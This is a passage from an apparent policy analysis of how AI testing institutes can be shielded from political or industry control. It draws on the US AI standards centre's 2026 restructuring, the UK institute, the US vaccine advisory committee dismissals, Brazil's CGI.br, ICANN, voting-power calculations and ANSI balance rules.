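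The order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Trump assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to measure the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in a classified process. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, adds that the centre was expected to go on testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave work the centre was already doing to a new group.

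Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for less than two months, also became acting head of the centre.

By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The duties listed on the centre's official NIST page still include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

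The centre's reporting line changed more than its list of duties. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of the year's events.

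### What stopped and what continued

The centre has still published some work, although the Associated Press writes that it has stopped publishing its research. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported instruction, it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as probably the most capable then available for anyone to download, and finds that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Under its newest name, the centre has also published draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, and NIST is taking comments on it until February 2027.

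The centre has therefore continued to publish methods and at least one set of findings about a foreign model. Even its work on Chinese models has narrowed, according to the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, who asked in a letter to Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in them (Khanna, 2026).

A partial halt to publication may mislead the public more than a complete one. If a government's testers publish the weaknesses of foreign models but withhold those of domestic models, readers may wrongly conclude that the domestic ones are safer, even if every published report is accurate. The centre has not published a rule for which findings it will release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it selects them this way.

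Some of the secrecy may be justified. A report on how well a model finds flaws in software could help attackers choose their tools, and officials were worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons when they ordered the pause. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd accepted this concern, praised the NSA's expertise and asked only that the centre be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick a copy, although the centre formally belonged to Lutnick's department.

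### Domination without clear evidence of capture

These events support the first half of the premise. The executive branch removed a director in four days, took down a public notice within about a week and stopped most reports on AI models soon afterwards, all without a vote in Congress.

The centre's superiors could always overrule it, so it was never independent. The second half of the claim, that the body then loses its independence, is therefore not quite right. Its superiors left it alone for most of its first two years, which may have looked much like independence from outside.

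The "single actor" was also less united than the premise implies. The Commerce Department was the centre's formal parent, but the White House overrode its choice of director, and the Treasury and the NSA gained work that some officials thought belonged to the centre. Gold reports that some people in the administration wanted all testing to go through the NSA, while others thought only the centre had the right staff. A body under one government can therefore suffer from rivalries within that government. The new reporting line to the White House was also informal, so an organisation chart will not always show who is in control.

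It is harder to show that anyone captured the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might be politicising decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, likewise argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

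But the largest AI companies do not seem to have wanted the centre weakened. OpenAI called for a stronger one in the same weeks that officials were restricting it, and much of the industry saw the centre as its natural contact in government. Semafor reported that companies also worried when the administration decided not to publish its framework for reviewing models. Their support for the centre makes it unlikely that the industry as a whole caused the halt. It does not prove that the centre served the public well, since companies may have preferred it because it was friendly and had no power over them. The hostility to Anthropic points more towards a government pursuing its own quarrels, and the secrecy could reflect either those quarrels or a real concern for security.

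Other people quoted by the Associated Press thought that moving closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because the centre had little influence where it was, and freedom to publish is of little use to a technical body that nobody consults. Earlier in 2026, the centre appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the government blocked it and another of the company's models. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

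However, a centre could advise the president and publish its results without losing its influence inside government. If it advises the president but doesn't publish, the public must trust the president to act on what it finds.

### The British institute under similar control

The British government has just as much formal power over its institute. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced its new name in February 2025, he said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not look at freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. The institute also gained a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse of AI.

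This did narrow the institute's work, and a single minister could announce the change in a speech. But the institute continued the work on dangerous capabilities that it had done from the start. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models in mid-2026 listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. The British institute is much larger and better funded, so its independence from ministers cannot explain the difference.

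The UK's AI Security Institute is close to the centre of power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Regulators draw on its work in their decisions, and it works with the national cybersecurity agency. This supports the view that closeness to power will bring the American centre influence. It also counts against the simple claim that a body under one authority will soon stop doing useful work.

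The British institute still depends on ministers' restraint. Kyle said in November 2024 that the government would legislate to make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund and oversee but do not run from day to day. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced the bill. A minister could stop the institute's reports without Parliament's approval, so its good record reflects how recent governments have chosen to behave and gives no assurance about the next one.

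### Seventeen experts and one appointing official

A board of outside experts might resist pressure better than a single director. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) was such a board. It advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. Its members are mostly doctors and scientists from outside the government, and their recommendations help determine which vaccines insurers and a federal programme for children must pay for.

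On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the US vaccine advisory committee. Two days later he named eight replacements. Several had publicly criticised vaccines or the official response to COVID-19, and one withdrew before the first meeting. That month the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative that earlier reviews had found safe. In September it replaced the general recommendation of COVID-19 vaccination with case-by-case decisions. In December it voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, which had been routine in the United States since the 1990s. Where the mother had tested negative for the virus, it left the choice to parents and doctors.

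The old members had expertise, and there were more of them than on most boards. Their fixed terms ended in different years, a common way of stopping any one government from choosing everyone. None of this helped, because the official who appointed them could also dismiss them early. Staggered terms protect a board only if its members can usually expect to finish them. The 17 members also did not answer to separate organisations that could each have insisted on keeping its representative, as the members of a board chosen by several groups might.

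The law did offer some protection, but slowly. A US statute requires federal advisory committees to have fairly balanced membership and to guard against improper influence by the official who appoints them. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the appointments of 13 of Kennedy's members and the votes the new committee had taken. The judge found that Kennedy had probably broken the rules for forming such a committee. The order was provisional and open to appeal, and it did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. It came nine months after the dismissals, and an institute that tests AI could face several generations of models in that time.

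The judge also suspended a change that the committee had never voted on. The CDC had recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases, and in January 2026 it cut that number to 11. So an authority that controls a board's membership may also be able to bypass the board, unless the law requires it to wait for the board's advice.

### Protection from dismissal

The usual American remedy is to let a president remove an agency's leaders only for a good reason. Congress did this in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The president could remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld the restriction in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. Many other agencies have relied on that ruling since.

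Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without citing any of these reasons. She sued, and a lower court ordered the government to let her return. On 22 September 2025, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while the case continued, with three of the nine justices dissenting. The Court also agreed to consider whether such restrictions violate the separation of powers, whether it should overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and whether judges may prevent a removal at all. It heard arguments that December.

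The case matters for AI institutes even though CAISI's director never had this protection. If presidents may remove commissioners at will, Congress cannot secure an AI agency's independence just by giving its leaders fixed terms and protection from dismissal. In an earlier order in 2025, the Court suggested that the Federal Reserve, the central bank, is different, partly because it is "quasi-private". An AI testing agency inside a department would struggle to claim the same exception.

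Congress could still write the centre's duties into law. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would do so, and would order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST or make it a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Transformer argues that this would help insulate the centre from political influence. It would at least make the centre harder to abolish, but a case at the Pentagon suggests it might not keep the centre's reports public. In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office to check independently whether new weapons work. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 two members of Congress demanded to know why the office had taken all its public reports off its website. A law would protect publication better if it set deadlines for reports and limited the grounds for withholding them.

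Because of these weaknesses, some people look for independence outside the state. After the changes at ACIP, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, and groups of states began to issue joint advice. A health secretary cannot dismiss the academy's experts, but the academy has no power to decide what a federal programme pays for. Parents also now have to choose between two official-looking schedules.

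An outside AI institute would face a similar trade-off. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that some risks are hard for anyone but the government to measure, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A private tester may also depend on the state for its authority. Another draft American bill would have the centre license independent verification organizations, private bodies that audit AI models. Whoever controlled the centre could then influence the auditors by deciding which to license.

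### The democratic case for political control

Many people would object that a government ought to be able to do most of this. An institute that voters cannot influence may keep following its founders' priorities. Biden's officials created the American institute without Congress, so it is hard to see why Trump's should not have been free to rename it and change its duties.

Kennedy's defenders can make the same argument about vaccines. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members of the committee, and the health department said that without removals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Kennedy also accused the old committee of conflicts of interest and said that replacing every member would restore public trust. Rules that keep politicians out also protect a board that an industry has already won over, as they would have done here if Kennedy had been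 right about the conflicts.

This objection is strongest for decisions about priorities. The choice between spending a public institute's money on cyberattacks or on bias is partly a question of values, and a minister who makes it openly can defend it in Parliament and at the next election. Kyle announced the British change in a speech, and Lutnick's announcement in 2025 was also public.

The accountability argument is much weaker for findings. Winning an election does not give anyone authority over whether a model can help build a weapon, and voters cannot judge a government's AI policy well if the government decides which test results they see. The argument also depends on people knowing who gave an instruction. In the American case, voters learned about the halt to reports and the informal reporting line mostly from unnamed officials, months before any election in which they could respond.

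A technical institute with no regulatory powers is also easier to insulate from political control than a regulator. A commission that fines a company uses the state's power, and there is a good case that someone voters can remove should answer for that. A testing institute only reports its findings, which the government can ignore if it is willing to explain why. A legislature could therefore let ministers set the institute's broad priorities in published instructions, and require them to state a reason for dismissing its director or withholding a result. Security would sometimes be a good reason, and a committee of legislators with access to secret material could check whether it was the real reason.

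## Appointment by several constituencies: the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee and ICANN

One official appointed all 17 members of the American vaccine committee and could therefore replace them within days. At the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) and ICANN, the two precedents that CEBRI cites for a shared AI institute, several groups choose their own representatives to the board, so no single official picks everyone. Both bodies have survived serious disputes over who should control them, though this method of appointment was only part of the reason.

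### How Brazil governs .br

Two Brazilian ministries set up the committee in 1995, and at first the government chose its members. President Lula established its present form in Decree 4.829 of 3 September 2003. The committee sets strategic guidelines for the internet in Brazil, recommends technical standards and oversees domain names ending in .br. It does not license or fine companies.

The committee has 21 members, according to CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre o Projeto de Lei nº 4.557/2024* (2025). Nine come from the state, including six from ministries and one from Anatel, the telecoms regulator. Business and civil society have four seats each, the scientific community has three, and an internet expert has one. The science ministry's representative coordinates the committee. The state is two votes short of a majority, or arguably one, because the science ministry names the expert under the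 decree.

Organisations elect the other 11 members to unpaid three-year terms. An association registers in one sector, joins that sector's electoral college and may nominate a candidate. Several associations can nominate the same person, who must accept and choose one sector to represent. The decree divides the four business seats among internet providers, telecoms companies, the hardware and software industry, and firms that use the internet. Telecoms companies therefore cannot win all four, however many associations they register.

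The government still has some influence over these elections, because ministers must issue an ordinance before each one. According to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 7 de maio de 2026* (2026), the 2026 ordinance was still waiting for a minister's signature on 7 May. It appeared in the official gazette only in June. Bucco (2026), in *Governo publica regras para eleições de 2026 do CGI.br*, lists the seven members of the commission that decides which organisations may vote: three people who represent ministries on the committee, the internet expert, the committee's executive secretary and two managers from its executive arm. Decisions need a two-thirds majority, or five votes, so the three ministry representatives could block any decision if they acted together. An organisation that loses can appeal to the full committee, and members standing for re-election may not take part in decisions about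 the vote.

The committee created NIC.br, a private non-profit organisation, to carry out its decisions. NIC.br registers .br names, runs exchange points where networks pass traffic to each other, handles security incidents and publishes statistics on internet use. It charges a standard annual fee of 40 reais per name, which would bring in roughly 200 million reais a year from the 5.3 million names registered in late 2024. None of this money comes from the federal budget, so the committee can make its own plans. In May 2026 the committee approved a partnership with state research foundations worth 150 million reais, of which 10 million would help set up the National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the federal AI project that overlaps with CEBRI's proposed institute.

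NIC.br's private status gives it limited protection, because the members of CGI.br elect NIC.br's seven-person board and must give three seats to government representatives. A president who changed CGI.br by rewriting the decree would also change who elects the board that controls the money.

### Attempts to change who is in charge

In August 2017, under President Michel Temer, the ministry then responsible for both science and communications opened a public consultation on changing the committee's composition, elections and powers. It had not discussed the plan with the committee first. Civil society members objected, and digital rights groups in Brazil and abroad campaigned against what many of them saw as an attempt to give telecoms companies more influence. No new decree followed, and the distribution of seats is the same today.

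A more general threat came in April 2019, when President Jair Bolsonaro ordered the abolition of federal councils that earlier governments had created by decree. That June the Supreme Court provisionally ruled that he could not abolish councils mentioned in a statute. The ruling protected CGI.br because the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law of 2014, provides for the government to consult it. But the Marco Civil does not set the number of seats or specify who elects the members. A decree sets both, so a president could still change them by issuing a new one.

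*PL 4557/2024*, a bill filed by federal deputy Silas Câmara (2024), would put the committee under Anatel but barely change the balance of seats.

| | Decree of 2003 | Bill 4557/2024 |
|---|---|---|
| State seats | 9 of 21 | 10 of 22 |
| Business seats | 4 | 4 |
| Civil society seats | 4 | 4 |
| Scientific seats | 3 | 4 |
| Internet expert | 1 | None |
| Coordinator | Science ministry | Anatel |
| Who sets strategic guidelines | The committee | Anatel |
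| Who runs .br | NIC.br, under the committee | Anatel, directly or through a body it selects |

Under the bill, members from outside the state would keep their majority but have little left to decide. The committee could propose research, recommend standards and discuss questions referred to it, while Anatel would take over the guidelines and the domain names. The bill would also leave the method of choosing members to later regulation, so elections would no longer be certain. This is probably the clearest example in either case that the number of seats a group holds is a poor measure of its control.

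Câmara argued that a body responsible for something so important should not rest on "a simple decree", because this leaves it open to sudden changes. He also objected that it does not regularly account to any supervisor for its money. The first complaint is correct, and should worry the committee's supporters as much as its critics. On the second, CGI.br replied that it publishes records of its meetings and that NIC.br publishes its accounts. Câmara also praised the way the two bodies had run .br, which makes it harder to see why they needed a new supervisor. A law could have confirmed the existing arrangement instead.

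CGI.br complained that nobody had consulted it. Businesses and internet organizations supported the committee. In May 2025 the information technology industry praised its work and opposed the bill in ABES's *Manifesto do setor de TI sobre o PL 4557/2024* (2025). A month later, the head of the Internet Society, an international non-profit, appealed to Brazilian lawmakers in *Protect and Promote Collaborative Internet Governance in Brazil* (2025). LAC-IX (2025), an association of internet exchange points in Latin America and the Caribbean, added its support in July. LACNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the region, named two more bills that it feared would help put the committee under Anatel.

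These allies have their own interests. Several belong to the same technical community as NIC.br, and software firms may simply prefer having a seat on a committee to answering to a regulator. Their support is still good evidence that sharing control of a body creates defenders, because people who help run it have something to lose if one party takes it over. CAISI, the American AI centre, also had supporters in industry, but none of them had a formal say in its future.

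The manifesto called the bill unconstitutional because members of Congress may not initiate changes to the structure of the executive branch. If this is right, CGI.br is protected from Congress because it is part of the executive, but the president may reorganise it for the same reason. The argument would therefore weaken the industry's case if the threat came from the president.

None of the bills had taken effect by June 2026. The committee was still meeting under the science ministry's coordinator, with Anatel's representative as one of many members, and was preparing elections for the same seats. The resistance may have helped, but most bills in Brazil's Congress never become law, even without a campaign against them.

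### Pressure from a fellow member

Anatel could weaken the committee without winning control of it. In April 2025 the regulator's board announced that it would revoke Norm 4, a 1995 rule that keeps much of the internet outside Anatel's authority by treating internet access as separate from telecommunications. According to Tribuna de Minas, Alexandre Freire, who led on the proposal, argued that the distinction caused tax disputes and that a coming tax reform would make it irrelevant. Internet providers replied that the rule had allowed small companies to compete. Komaitis called Anatel's moves "a political power grab" in *O golpe silencioso contra a internet no Brasil*, an opinion article that NIC.br carried on its site.

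Freire also represents Anatel on the committee. In November 2025 the members discussed a statement on cybersecurity, soon after the president's security office had suggested turning Anatel into an agency for telecommunications and cybersecurity. According to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 14 de novembro de 2025* (2025), Freire said he would abstain and objected to a call for centres handling security incidents to act neutrally. A member from the communications ministry feared that another passage might be read as criticism of giving new duties to existing agencies such as Anatel. The coordinator removed the reference to neutrality, kept one to the centres' independence and reworded the other passage. The statement then passed without objection.

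The state could not stop the statement, but its representatives softened it. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the committee unanimously approved a technical note on blocking websites and apps. A business member had raised the blocking of disinformation, the most contentious use of the method, and others preferred to leave it for a separate discussion (CGI.br, *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026*, 2026). This is a reasonable way to prepare policy advice, and the rewording in November may have made the text clearer, but it would be a bad way to report a test result. If an AI model's safeguards failed, the companies and ministries on the board should not be able to bargain over the wording of the report.

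Brazil's government has not proposed to govern AI in the same way. Under the president's AI bill, a council of ministries and the data protection agency would have the highest authority, and the two committees of outsiders would only advise. In January, CGI.br (2026) asked for a seat on one of these committees, citing its 30 years of experience, but the seat would give it no part in the council's decisions.

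### ICANN and the end of American stewardship

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit corporation in California, founded in 1998. It decides which internet address endings, such as .com and .org, may exist, and signs contracts with the organisations, called registries, that run many of them. Companies called registrars sell individual names to the public.

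ICANN's board has 16 voting members. The organisations that distribute internet addresses choose two, the managers of national endings such as .br choose two, and the groups concerned with generic endings such as .com choose two. Representatives of individual internet users choose one. A nominating committee, most of whose members come from the same constituencies, selects eight, and the chief executive has the remaining seat. Government officials may not be directors, but governments have an advisory committee that sends a non-voting member to the board.

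For its first 18 years ICANN also answered to the United States. The Commerce Department held the contract for the technical functions at the top of the system and had to authorise changes to the root zone, the master list of domain endings. It rarely interfered openly, but in 2005 it asked ICANN to delay a planned .xxx ending for pornography after receiving thousands of complaints. Other governments also objected, and ICANN's board rejected the plan in 2007. In 2010 an independent review panel found that the board had not followed ICANN's own rules on neutral treatment. This internal check worked, but the board did not approve .xxx until 2011, four years after rejecting it.

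In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. Many of ICANN's constituencies worried that the directors would then answer to nobody in particular, because the American contract had been the main outside restraint on the board. The constituencies insisted on new powers before the contract ended. Some wanted to become legal members of the corporation, with wide rights under California law. The board resisted, and the constituencies settled for a narrower arrangement that still lets them enforce certain powers in court. Four American states sued to stop the handover at the last moment, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

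Five groups now exercise these powers together as the "Empowered Community". They represent address organisations, managers of national endings, the groups concerned with generic endings, individual users and governments. They can reject ICANN's budget and strategic plans, and the board cannot change its most important bylaws without their approval. They can also remove directors:

- **A director chosen by one constituency.** That constituency can remove its own director by a three-quarters vote.
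- **A director chosen by the nominating committee.** Three of the five groups must agree, and no more than one may object.
- **The whole board.** Four groups must agree, and no more than one may object.

This is shared control in the strict sense, since the board cannot take some decisions alone. The thresholds also make it hard for an industry to dismiss directors it dislikes, unless it can win over several quite different groups. But they also protect a bad board, and the powers cover only a list of decisions that does not include contracts with registries.

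### The sale of .org

That gap mattered in June 2019, when ICANN renewed its contract with Public Interest Registry, the Internet Society's non-profit that ran the .org domain. The new contract removed the limit on the price of .org names, which charities and campaign groups use worldwide. Nearly all of the more than 3,000 people and organisations that commented on the plan opposed it, but ICANN's staff went ahead without a board vote.

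In November the Internet Society announced that it would sell the registry for $1.135 billion to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm advised by a former chief executive of ICANN. Ethos would turn the registry into a for-profit company and add $360 million of debt, and charities feared that their fees would pay for the profits and the debt. Ethos offered to limit price rises for some years and to set up a council that could veto certain changes to policies on free expression and user data. Critics said the new owners would have too much influence over who sat on the council. The Internet Society, which now defends shared governance in Brazil, argued that the sale would give it a secure income for its work.

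ICANN had to decide whether to consent to the sale. Its own constituency for non-commercial users opposed it, as did hundreds of non-profits and several members of the US Congress. In January 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, demanded documents from ICANN. He had the authority to intervene because ICANN is a Californian public benefit corporation, which the attorney general supervises. On 15 April, shortly before the board was due to decide, he sent a letter urging it to refuse and warning that his office would take whatever action was needed to protect the non-profit community. The board postponed its decision, then withheld its consent on 30 April, citing the debt, the loss of non-profit status and the lack of firm protection for .org's users.

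Nobody outside the boardroom can know how the directors would have voted without Becerra's letter. They gave good reasons, most of which opponents had already raised. But when ICANN removed the price limit in 2019, the same constituencies existed and the same kind of people objected, and ICANN ignored them. The comparison is imperfect because the sale was a larger matter, which the board itself had to decide. Still, the most obvious new element in 2020 was a public official with legal power over the corporation. It seems likely that outside pressure changed the outcome, even if the board's own reasons also mattered.

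The Empowered Community could not veto the sale. Its members could only have threatened to remove directors, which would have required an alliance across several groups within weeks, and they did not try. A registrar, Namecheap, challenged the decision on the price limit through ICANN's formal review. In December 2022, when the contract was more than three years old, a panel partly upheld the complaint and criticised ICANN for making the decision without enough openness.

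The constituencies had access to ICANN's meetings and knew its procedures, and they helped turn a contract clause into a public scandal before the deal closed. This is close to the role Ayres and Braithwaite hoped public interest groups would play in tripartism, except that Becerra held the power to enforce the law. An AI institute inside a government department would have no equivalent official, and a private one would need to be sure that such an official existed and was willing to act.

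### The industry inside ICANN

Critics have long complained that ICANN serves the companies that sell domain names. Registries and registrars provide most of its income through fees on the names they sell. They can also afford to send staff to every working group, year after year, while most non-profits depend on volunteers. In the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domain endings such as .com, companies with ICANN contracts form one of two houses, and both houses normally have to support a new policy. These companies can therefore block rules they dislike, even though their house directly chooses only one of the board's 16 voting members.

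ICANN's reputation suffered most in 2011. In June the board voted to allow many more domain endings, a decision worth a great deal to companies that hoped to run them. Within weeks its chair, Peter Dengate Thrush, left at the end of his term and joined one of these companies. ICANN tightened its conflict-of-interest rules later that year. Critics also point to 2020, when ICANN let Verisign, the registry for .com, raise its prices, and Verisign agreed to pay ICANN $20 million over five years for internet security work.

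None of this proves capture. New domain endings gave buyers more choice, the US government had already agreed to higher .com prices, and Dengate Thrush might have voted the same way without his new job. But the pattern is what one would expect if an industry had more influence than its share of seats suggests. The 2016 reforms did little about this because they aimed to stop the board from ignoring its constituencies. They offer less protection when the most active constituency has the most money at stake.

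### Domain names and AI tests

CGI.br and ICANN have outlasted several governments, which is some evidence that shared bodies are harder to take over. But two cases are a weak sample, and a search for precedents tends to find the bodies that lasted. Both also had advantages that another institute could lack. They run services that millions of people would immediately miss if a botched takeover disrupted them, they have their own income, and their technical communities extend well beyond any one country.

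A body's survival is also a poor measure of whether it has been captured. A company that is content with a body has no reason to attack it, so a body that has faced few attacks could be independent, or it could never trouble anyone powerful.

The two bodies differ even more from an AI institute in the work they do. Almost everyone on their boards wants domain names to resolve correctly, and a member who sabotaged the system would harm itself. An AI company has no such stake in an accurate report that its newest model helps people build weapons. CGI.br does not test the products of the companies whose representatives sit on it. ICANN comes a little closer, because it enforces contracts against registries and registrars, but it does not publish judgements on whether their products are dangerous. Its record is most open to question in its dealings with those companies.

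An AI institute that copied these models would need to change at least two things. A statute should fix the seats and how the constituencies fill them, so that a president could not change the board's makeup by decree. The shared powers should also cover the decisions that matter most in testing. ICANN's list of shared powers included budgets and bylaws but not the contract for .org. For a testing institute, leaving out the decision to withhold a report would be a similar omission.

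## How seats and votes are divided

A statute can reserve seats on a shared board for each constituency and let each fill its own. It must also set how many seats each constituency gets and how many votes a decision needs, because these numbers determine who can pass a decision and who can block one. A group's power on a board can differ a good deal from its share of the seats.

### Seats and voting power

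In 1954, the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power. In their model, the members of a board join a coalition in favour of a proposal one at a time. The member who brings the coalition up to the number of votes it needs is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal. The indices of all the members add up to 1.

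The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee gives 9 of its 21 seats to the state, 4 to business, 4 to civil society, 3 to scientists and 1 to an internet expert. It usually works by consensus, but suppose that a board with the same division needs 11 votes for a decision and that each constituency always votes as a bloc.

The state is pivotal if the blocs that join before it have at least 2 votes but no more than 10. Its chance of this depends on when it joins:

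- If it joins first, it has only its own 9 votes and cannot be pivotal.
- If it joins second, it is pivotal unless the expert came first, so in three cases out of four.
- If it joins third, it is always pivotal, because any two of the other blocs have between 4 and 8 votes.
- If it joins fourth, it is pivotal unless business, civil society and the scientists have already reached 11 without it, so again in three cases out of four.
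- If it joins last, the others already have 12 votes and do not need it.

Each position is equally likely, so the state's index is (0 + ¾ + 1 + ¾ + 0) ÷ 5, which is ½. The expert's index is 0 because the expert is pivotal only if the blocs ahead have exactly 10 votes, and no combination of 9, 4, 4 and 3 makes 10. Business, civil society and the scientists each have an index of ⅙, although the scientists have one seat fewer than the other two, because any one of the three can give the state a majority, and all three have to agree to form a majority without it.

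Raising the number of votes needed from 11 to 14 (two-thirds of the board) changes these figures in ways a designer might not expect.

| Bloc | Seats | Share of seats | Power if 11 votes are needed | Power if 14 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 9 | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| Business | 4 | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| Civil society | 4 | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| Scientists | 3 | 14% | 17% | 7% |
| Internet expert | 1 | 5% | 0% | 7% |

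A two-thirds rule strengthens the largest bloc here, the state, although it may seem to protect smaller groups. The other blocs have only 12 votes between them, so they can no longer pass anything without the state. The scientists lose more than half of their power and end up with the same amount as the expert, who has a third as many seats.

This analysis assumes that each constituency votes as a bloc, but real ones often do not. A science ministry may disagree with a telecoms regulator, and small internet providers may disagree with large telecoms companies. If the state's nine members voted together while the other 12 voted as individuals, the state's index would rise to 9/13, or 69%. A minority that votes together gains most when everyone else is divided, which is a reason to expect a government that instructs its representatives to have more influence than its share of seats suggests.

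The index also treats every order of joining as equally likely, so it leaves out friendships, persuasion and control of the agenda. If the state and business always voted together, they would have 13 votes and could decide everything under simple majority rule. The calculation is most useful before a board exists, when nobody knows who will ally with whom. The designers of an AI institute could use it to see, for example, that a ministry two votes short of a majority could still have three times the power of any other member.

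### Caps on the share of one interest

Standards organisations have long used balance rules to stop one interest from taking over a committee. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits the bodies that write many of the technical standards used in the United States. ANSI (2025) sets out the requirements for these bodies, and ANSI (2026) required them to confirm that they comply with that edition to keep their accreditation.

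The balance rule applies to the "consensus body", the group whose vote counts as evidence of agreement on a standard. No single interest category should make up more than one-third of its members for safety standards, or a majority for other standards. The organisation running the process must consider at least three categories: producers, users and a general interest category for people who fit nowhere else. It may add others, such as labour, insurers or testing laboratories, but may not invent categories to get around the limits.

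ANSI generally classifies participants by the business of their employer or of whoever sponsors their participation. If a manufacturer pays a consultant to attend, the consultant would normally count as a producer. This matters for AI because a university researcher or campaign group may depend on an AI company for money, and a cap on company seats does little to limit the company's influence if its grantees fill the others.

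A separate rule bans dominance, which ANSI defines as authority or influence "by reason of superior leverage, strength, or representation" that shuts out fair consideration of other views. This covers more than the power to decide alone. Even on a committee that meets the one-third cap, a firm with one seat could break the rule if every other member depended on its technology.

ANSI's rules on dominance and balance are weaker than they sound. ANSI bans dominance but says only that a process "should" have a balance of interests. It calls the one-third cap the historical criterion and may approve an alternative. If a committee lacks balance, the organisation must reach out to under-represented groups, but it can continue work before they join. ANSI requires no test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing, and the people with most reason to complain may be those who could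 not afford to follow the committee's work.

The cap matters most in combination with the voting rule. In an example ANSI gives, a majority of members must vote, and at least two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, must be in favor. On a safety committee of 21, producers could have 7 seats. If everyone votes, the other 14 members have exactly the two-thirds needed to pass a standard that all the producers oppose. If one of the 14 abstains, approval falls to 13 out of 20, or 65%, and the standard fails. ANSI reduces this risk by letting absent members vote before or after a meeting, though it cannot make them vote.

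A capped group can also have more power than its seats suggest if the other members are divided. With a simple majority, a bloc of 7 facing 14 individual voters holds a third of the seats but has a voting power index of 7/15, or 47%. The cap protects against one category passing a standard alone when everyone votes, but it does not make that category equal in power to the others.

### How steel companies outvoted a plastic pipe

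A balance rule also protects only the stage of a process it applies to, as the American electrical industry found in 1980. The National Fire Protection Association, a private organisation, publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. States and cities across the country adopt the code as law, many without changes, so builders struggle to use a product it leaves out.

Carlon, a company owned by Indian Head, sold plastic tubing to carry electrical wires through walls and floors. The product competed with steel tubing, of which Allied Tube & Conduit was the largest American producer. In 1978 Carlon asked the association to add plastic tubing to the code. The proposal went to one of the association's code-making panels, on which manufacturers served alongside groups such as electricians, builders, hospitals and testing laboratories. The panel approved it in December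 1979.

The association's members then had to confirm the decision at their annual meeting in May 1980, where no cap applied. Anyone who had been a member for at least 30 days could vote, and companies could pay for other people to join. According to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed when the case reached an appeals court, Allied agreed with other steel companies to sign up enough new members to defeat the proposal. Allied itself paid the dues and expenses of 155 people.

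In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Allied's lawyer did not dispute the main figures. He told the justices that the steel companies had 230 votes between them, and that Allied's recruits included executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The plastic tubing lost the vote by 394 to 390. According to the Court's opinion, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke at the meeting.

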